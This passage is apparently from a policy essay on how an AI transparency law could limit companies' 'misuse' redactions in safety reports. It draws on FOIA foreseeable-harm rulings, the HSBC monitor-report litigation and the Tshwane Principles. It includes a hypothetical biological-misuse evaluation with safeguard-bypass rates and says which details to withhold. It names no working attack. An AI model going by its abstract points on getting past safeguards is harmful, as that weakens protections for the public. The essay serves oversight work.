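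The leading case on the test concerns records of an FBI impersonation. In June 2007, an agent posing as an Associated Press employee sent a link to someone who was emailing bomb threats to a high school in Washington State. The link installed software that led the FBI to a 15-year-old student. The public learned of the impersonation in 2014, and the Associated Press and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested the records.

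In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021), Judge Millett wrote for the D.C. Circuit that an agency must explain how releasing the specific information it wants to withhold "would", not merely "could", damage its deliberations. It may group similar records, but it must show the harm for each group.

The FBI met this test for emails in which its director and senior staff discussed how to defend their undercover tactics during the controversy. It did not meet the test for a draft report by the Justice Department's inspector general, even though the draft was privileged. The FBI had tried to justify withholding all its deliberative records with two general paragraphs, and Millett found that their wording had barely changed since a 2008 case, eight years before the test became law.

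Judge Rogers (2024), in *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice*, confirmed that the foreseeable-harm test applies to every exemption except Exemption 3. Even when an exemption covers a whole record, the agency must release any part it can reasonably separate and publish without foreseeable harm. In 2025 the same court sent another case back because the government had looked only for passages outside the exemption, according to the Department of Justice's *Rudometkin v. United States*. But the court accepted a nearly boilerplate account of the harm, because the records concerned the choice of a senior military judge and the risk to frank discussion was obvious.

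The foreseeable harm test adds less to exemptions that already require danger. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard* lists several trial court rulings that do not require agencies to show harm separately under Exemption 7(E), at least where they have already shown a risk that people will evade the law. Mulvey and Holzerland's *Updates from the Courts* describes a similar 2024 ruling that foreseeable harm is "always present" when an agency uses Exemption 1 properly, because officials can classify only information whose release would do damage. Judges can still demand a proper explanation. In September 2025, one rejected Exemption 1 claims that used identical boilerplate for each document, according to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI*.

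If a misuse exception defines danger loosely, a general harm test elsewhere in the law will probably not narrow it, as with Exemption 1. The strict standard therefore has to be in the exception itself.

The exception must also name the right interest. Some trial judges have held that Exemption 4, which covers business information, protects confidentiality itself, so any release counts as harm. A federal appeals court in New York rejected that reading in 2022 and required commercial or financial harm to the company. In a similar dispute over Exemption 7(D), which covers confidential sources, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Brown, 2025) asked the Supreme Court to require a separate showing of harm. The FBI had withheld witnesses' descriptions of the attackers in a 2015 mass shooting, arguing that colleagues might recognise whose account they were reading. An AI law could avoid such disputes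 by protecting people from injury or attack rather than protecting "security" or "confidentiality" in general.

### Did agencies withhold less?

The test has led some agencies to justify withholding records more fully. After the 2021 ruling, the government explained in much more detail how releasing a draft would damage future inspector general reviews. A trial judge accepted the explanation in 2022, and the draft stayed secret, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI*. The immigration service also filed a fuller explanation when a case about its asylum assessments returned to the trial court, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Amara Emuwa v. DHS*.

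There is little evidence that the public got more records as a result. The fall in full releases since 2011 is inconclusive because the mix of requests also changed. Exemption 5, which most worried Congress, makes up such a small share of citations that even a large improvement would not show clearly in the totals.

Researchers could do a better study by comparing similar requests that reached the same office shortly before and after 30 June 2016, because the test covers only requests made after that date. They might still underestimate the effect, since agencies already had a version of the test as policy and the D.C. Circuit did not explain the legal version in detail until 2021.

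The attorney general's 2022 guidelines ask agencies to confirm in their replies to requesters that they applied the harm test, but not all do. USIBWC, the American section of a boundary and water commission, answered "No" in its *2025 Chief FOIA Report* (2025) when asked whether its letters include this confirmation. It is only one small agency, and it may consider harm without mentioning it.

### The report on HSBC's safeguards

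The *Leopold* case shows that the outcome of a narrow danger claim may not determine what the public sees. In 2012 the bank HSBC accepted responsibility for failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering and agreed to let an outside monitor inspect them. The monitor's 2015 report was more than a thousand pages long. Like an outside assessment of an AI model, it examined whether a company's safeguards worked and where criminals might get past them.

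Judge John Gleeson read the report in an earlier case and concluded in 2016 that the court could publish much of it. He would have removed employees' identities, methods that criminals could exploit and most of the material about foreign countries. An appeals court reversed him on other grounds. Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed journalist, then requested the report under FOIA, and the Justice Department withheld all of it under Exemption 8, which protects bank supervision records.

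The department lost the first appeal because it did not meet its burden of proof. Its statements were vague and did not explain why Gleeson's redactions were insufficient. That burden is meant to prevent an agency from winning merely because a requester who has not seen the record can't disprove its claim.

Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then read Gleeson's version in private. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026), he found that a few more redactions would deal with the risk of helping criminals. For example, HSBC had objected to publishing criticism of some software, but the software's name was already blacked out, so a criminal would not know which banks used it.

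The department still won the right to withhold everything. It had obtained a sworn statement in which a British regulator said it might be less willing to share confidential information if any part of the report were released. Contreras accepted that releasing even "mundane" passages could have this effect, so no redaction could prevent it. Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed by the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supports the government.

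The regulator's concern may be real. Even so, the case shows that a strict misuse exception achieves little if the same law has a looser one for cooperation, trade secrets or confidentiality, because a company will cite whichever is easiest to meet.

The effect of a burden of proof also depends on how much proof a judge demands. Judge Contreras applied the usual rule, which accepts an agency's justification if it seems "logical" or "plausible". Someone who benefits from secrecy can easily meet that standard with a statement. An AI law could require a company to show that release would more likely than not increase a particular risk. The company should not have to show that an attack is likely, because even a small increase in the chance of a pandemic could justify secrecy.

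### What the Tshwane Principles add

FOIA is one country's law, and its rules on danger developed piecemeal. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, set out a more complete scheme. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The principles are recommendations that no government has to follow.

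Under the principles, a government may withhold information for national security only if disclosure poses "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm". The risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure, and secrecy must be the least restrictive way to prevent the harm. Officials must give specific reasons, including how serious and how likely the harm is, and they cannot cite embarrassment as a harm. These rules are stricter than FOIA's foreseeable-harm test, which doesn't generally require officials to weigh harm against the public interest. The statute that protects the Navy's blast maps does require this.

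Several other provisions would be useful in an AI law:

- A company that cites national security needs a public authority responsible for security to authorise or confirm the claim. SB 53 lets AI companies cite it on their own.
- The public should be able to learn how much the authority withheld, such as the number of pages.
- An independent body with access to the full text should review refusals quickly and cheaply.
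- Secrecy must have an end date or event. Extending it past the legal maximum requires a new decision by a different person, and the drafters recommend a review at least every five years.

The principles also forbid governments to withhold information about gross human rights violations on national security grounds. They set a strong presumption in favour of publishing certain other information, including risk assessments and management plans for especially hazardous facilities. That is more open than the American rules on chemical plants.

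The principles were written for governments, and a company's safety report raises different problems, including competition. They also include no evidence that countries with such rules keep fewer unnecessary secrets. They are most useful as a checklist of ways an exception can grow.

### Two harm tests applied to one AI report

The wording of the harm standard matters a lot. Suppose a developer tests whether its model would help someone without training plan a biological attack. Volunteers who use the model score 31 out of 100 on a planning exercise, compared with 22 for those who use only the internet. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the score with the model reaches 40. It also tries 200 times to get past the existing safeguards and succeeds six times.

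The loose test lets the company withhold anything that "could assist misuse". The strict test lets it withhold only details that "would materially increase a specific risk beyond public sources". The table assumes the company withholds everything each test allows.

| Item in the report | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company ran the test | Public | Public |
| 2. Testing ended two weeks before release | Public | Public |
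| 3. Name of the outside evaluator | Withheld: thieves could target its computers | Public |
| 4. Threshold of 40 | Withheld: attackers could learn what the company tolerates | Public |
| 5. Scores of 31 and 22 | Withheld: attackers could learn that the model helps | Public |
| 6. Six safeguard failures in 200 attempts | Withheld: attackers could decide to keep trying | Public |
| 7. A filter was off for four days last year, now fixed | Withheld: attackers could look for similar gaps | Public |
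| 8. The general type of trick that worked, not yet blocked | Withheld | Withheld until blocked |
| 9. Exact prompts that worked | Withheld | Withheld |
| 10. Laboratory protocols in the model's answers | Withheld | Withheld |
| Items the public sees | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10, then 8 |

Under the loose test, the public learns that the company evaluated the model but not whether it passed. Each of the company's reasons describes something an attacker might conceivably do. The strict test protects the three most dangerous items and still lets readers judge the safeguards.

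The count depends on which items are in the example, and experts could disagree about some of them. If the safeguards had failed in 120 of 200 attempts, attackers would learn from the published rate that almost anyone could succeed, and the strict test might justify delaying publication until the company fixed the safeguards. A collection of public protocols could also be more dangerous than each one separately. The company should then have to show what the collection adds, for instance that it would save an attacker months of work.

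A company could evade even the strict test by calling every increase in risk "material". The law could require the company to name the kind of attacker, explain what that person could do with the detail, and list the public sources it checked. Someone who reads the full report could then test the claim.

### Facts that stay public, and cutting around the rest

A list of facts that a company may never permanently withhold would protect readers when the harm standard fails. In the example, the list could include items 1 to 7: the test, when it was done, who did it, the threshold, the results, the rate of safeguard failures, and serious incidents once they are over. The list should also include any limits on what outside evaluators could examine.

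The law should require publication, because an agency or company can withdraw what it publishes voluntarily, as EPA did with its chemical plant map. No comparable list exists for AI, so there is no direct evidence that one would work. The main weakness of such a list is that a company could comply with a vague statement, such as that results were "within acceptable limits". The law should therefore require numbers, sample sizes and the comparison group.

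A fixed list could also force a company to reveal a flaw before it can fix it. The law could allow a short delay if an outside reader confirms the danger. That would have let Anthropic keep the gap in its contractor filters secret while closing it, but not afterwards.

For everything else, a segregability rule should limit each redaction to the words that create the danger. Gleeson and Contreras both thought targeted redactions could address the risk that the HSBC report would help criminals, which is good evidence that even a report on weaknesses need not be withheld in full. A company can evade this duty by putting dangerous details in every paragraph or by writing a summary so general that there is nothing to redact. To discourage this, the law could require evaluators to put methods and prompts in an annex separate from the results.

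### Reasons, readers and appeals

Written reasons address a different failure, the use of stock phrases. They helped in *Reporters Committee*, where the court could see that the FBI had recycled its arguments. But agencies learned to write better explanations without necessarily releasing more, and a company's lawyers could do the same. For item 9, a public note might read: "About 300 words removed. They contain prompts that still defeat a biological safeguard." A longer private note would explain how an attacker could use the prompts and why publishing even part of them would be dangerous.

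The private note is useful only if someone outside the company reads it together with the full text. Judges who relied on affidavits often accepted empty claims, but when Contreras read the HSBC report itself, he found that most of the danger claim did not justify secrecy. Outside readers can still disagree, since Gleeson read the same report and would have published much more of it. A company could evade this check by choosing a friendly reader or showing the reader only the redacted passages. The reader should therefore also see the original test records, to look for important results left out of the report.

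Readers outside government and the company also need to be able to start an appeal, because they may notice a suspicious gap that officials have no interest in pursuing. But a right to appeal can achieve little without staff and deadlines, as the declassification panel's backlog shows. Leopold requested the HSBC report in July 2019 and got the latest ruling in January 2026. After six and a half years, most information about an AI model would be out of date.

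A government can weaken review by understaffing it, without changing the law. OGIS, the federal FOIA ombuds office, reports in its *Annual Report 2026 for FY 2025* (2026) that full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell by 16% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Fees on the largest developers could pay for AI appeals. If the reviewer misses a deadline, the law could send the case to a court and require the reviewer to announce the delay, rather than publish the material automatically, which would be reckless if it contained a dangerous protocol.

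### Expiry, counts, audits and penalties

An expiry rule prevents secrecy from lasting after the danger has passed. A redaction about a weak safeguard could lapse when the company fixes the safeguard, much as secrecy about a software flaw ends after a patch. In the HSBC case, however, the Justice Department argued that repairs at one bank do not end the danger, because other banks may have the same weakness. Similarly, a prompt that works on several companies' models could remain dangerous after one company fixes its own. A company that makes this argument should have to test the prompt on the other models or ask their developers, and someone else should approve any extension. Otherwise extensions could become routine, as they did with classified documents. Laboratory protocols may need protection for decades, so their redactions should be reviewed on a set date rather than expire automatically.

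An AI regulator could track whether companies are using the exception more often by publishing how many redactions each company makes and on what grounds. The UK government's *Freedom of Information statistics January to March 2026 bulletin* gives similar figures for public bodies, which withheld information in response to 7,657 requests that quarter. They cited the cost of answering in 29% of these, vexatious or repeated requests in 3%, and other exemptions in the rest. The AI regulator should count redacted words as well as redactions, because a company could otherwise lower its total by merging twenty small redactions into one large one.

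Counting redactions doesn't show whether they were justified, so someone also has to audit them. An independent auditor could read a random sample of redactions from all developers each year and publish the share that failed the harm test. METR's questions about Anthropic's redactions would be a good starting point for the audit. If 10 of 100 sampled redactions failed, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to distinguish occasional mistakes from routine abuse. If a company made only five redactions, the auditor should check all of them.

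Sampling redactions would miss facts that a company left out of its report entirely. The auditor could therefore also pick, say, 20 tests at random from the company's internal records and check whether the report describes their results fairly. A company might keep worse records to avoid this, so the law would have to require companies to log every safety test before running it.

Penalties should make an unjustified claim of danger less attractive than an honest disclosure. There is little evidence that these penalties work, mainly because officials rarely use them. Penalties for releasing too much can backfire, as they did under the chemical plant law. An AI law should punish false or careless claims of danger and protect staff who publish in good faith after a proper review. Companies will defend bad claims as matters of opinion, so the detailed private reasons are important evidence of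 what they knew.

The table turns these choices into sample rules. The time limits are illustrative.

| Choice | Sample rule | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm standard | Withhold only what would materially increase a specific risk beyond public sources | FOIA since 2016, but stricter |
| Burden of proof | The company must show that this is more likely than not | FOIA |
| Protected facts | Publish tests, thresholds, results, failure rates and past incidents | Tshwane Principles |
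| Segregability | Cut the fewest words that prevent the harm | FOIA |
| Written reasons | Give a short reason in public and a full one in private | FRONTIER Act |
| Independent reader | An outsider reads the full report and the test records | EU code of practice, for the reports |
| Appeal | Anyone may appeal, with a decision in 60 days | Declassification panel, without its delays |
| Expiry | Review after a fix or 12 months, with a different person approving extensions | Tshwane Principles and software deadlines |
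| Counts and audits | Publish the number, length and grounds of redactions, and audit a random sample | UK statistics, for the counts |
| Penalties | Fine companies for knowingly or carelessly false claims | FRONTIER Act, for improper redactions |

### Could strict rules do harm?

Even a brief explanation or a set of figures can reveal a secret. In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld agencies' refusal to confirm or deny that they had certain intelligence records about 48 current and former members of Congress, according to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*. FOIA Advisor, a site that tracks these cases, describes a 2026 ruling that let the FBI withhold its quarterly payments to Twitter for answering legal requests, because the amounts would show how often the FBI used this technique.

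This is a good reason to be vague in some public explanations, but the company can still give the outside reader a full explanation. A regulator could also delay or combine counts that would expose a particular flaw. A company should almost never need to hide that a redaction exists, because it is already widely known that developers test for biological misuse.

The outside reader may come to share the company's interests. An evaluator wants to be invited back, and a regulator depends on the company for information. The HSBC monitor, whose job was to check the bank, argued that keeping the report confidential was best for the monitorship, while accepting that a redacted version was possible. This pressure would be reduced if the regulator assigned evaluators and the company paid into a common fund. A second reader could also recheck a sample of the first one's decisions. Neither measure helps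 much if few people are qualified and they all hope to work for the same companies.

Strict disclosure rules could also make testing less candid. Contreras doubted that banks under threat of prosecution would become far less cooperative if monitors' reports might be published, but he accepted that their employees would be more guarded. AI evaluators might likewise avoid writing down a worrying guess, or a company might avoid a test it expected to fail. The law can't make people frank even if it requires the test, but it could protect staff members' names and early opinions while requiring publication of the results. The D.C. Circuit drew a similar distinction between the FBI director's emails and a form that only corrected facts. The evidence on candour comes mostly from institutions that want confidentiality, so a regulator should check whether internal reports become less informative.

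AI makes the mosaic theory more plausible. A capable model can search thousands of papers and connect details that a person would miss, so a fact that is harmless today might complete a dangerous recipe. But if the model can find the same fact elsewhere, withholding it from a safety report gives little protection. Contreras handled this problem sensibly with the HSBC report. He accepted that criminals might combine scattered details, and concluded that those details should be removed rather than the whole report withheld.

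An AI company could test a mosaic claim before publishing a report. Outside experts could give a capable model the redacted report and access to public sources, then see whether it could reconstruct the missing prompts or protocols. If it succeeded only when the report included a particular sentence, that would be strong evidence for cutting the sentence. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence that the report was safe to publish, because a better model might succeed next year and the company could not take the report back. This justifies more caution about protocols that could help cause a pandemic than about failure rates or thresholds, which would be of little help even to a much better model.
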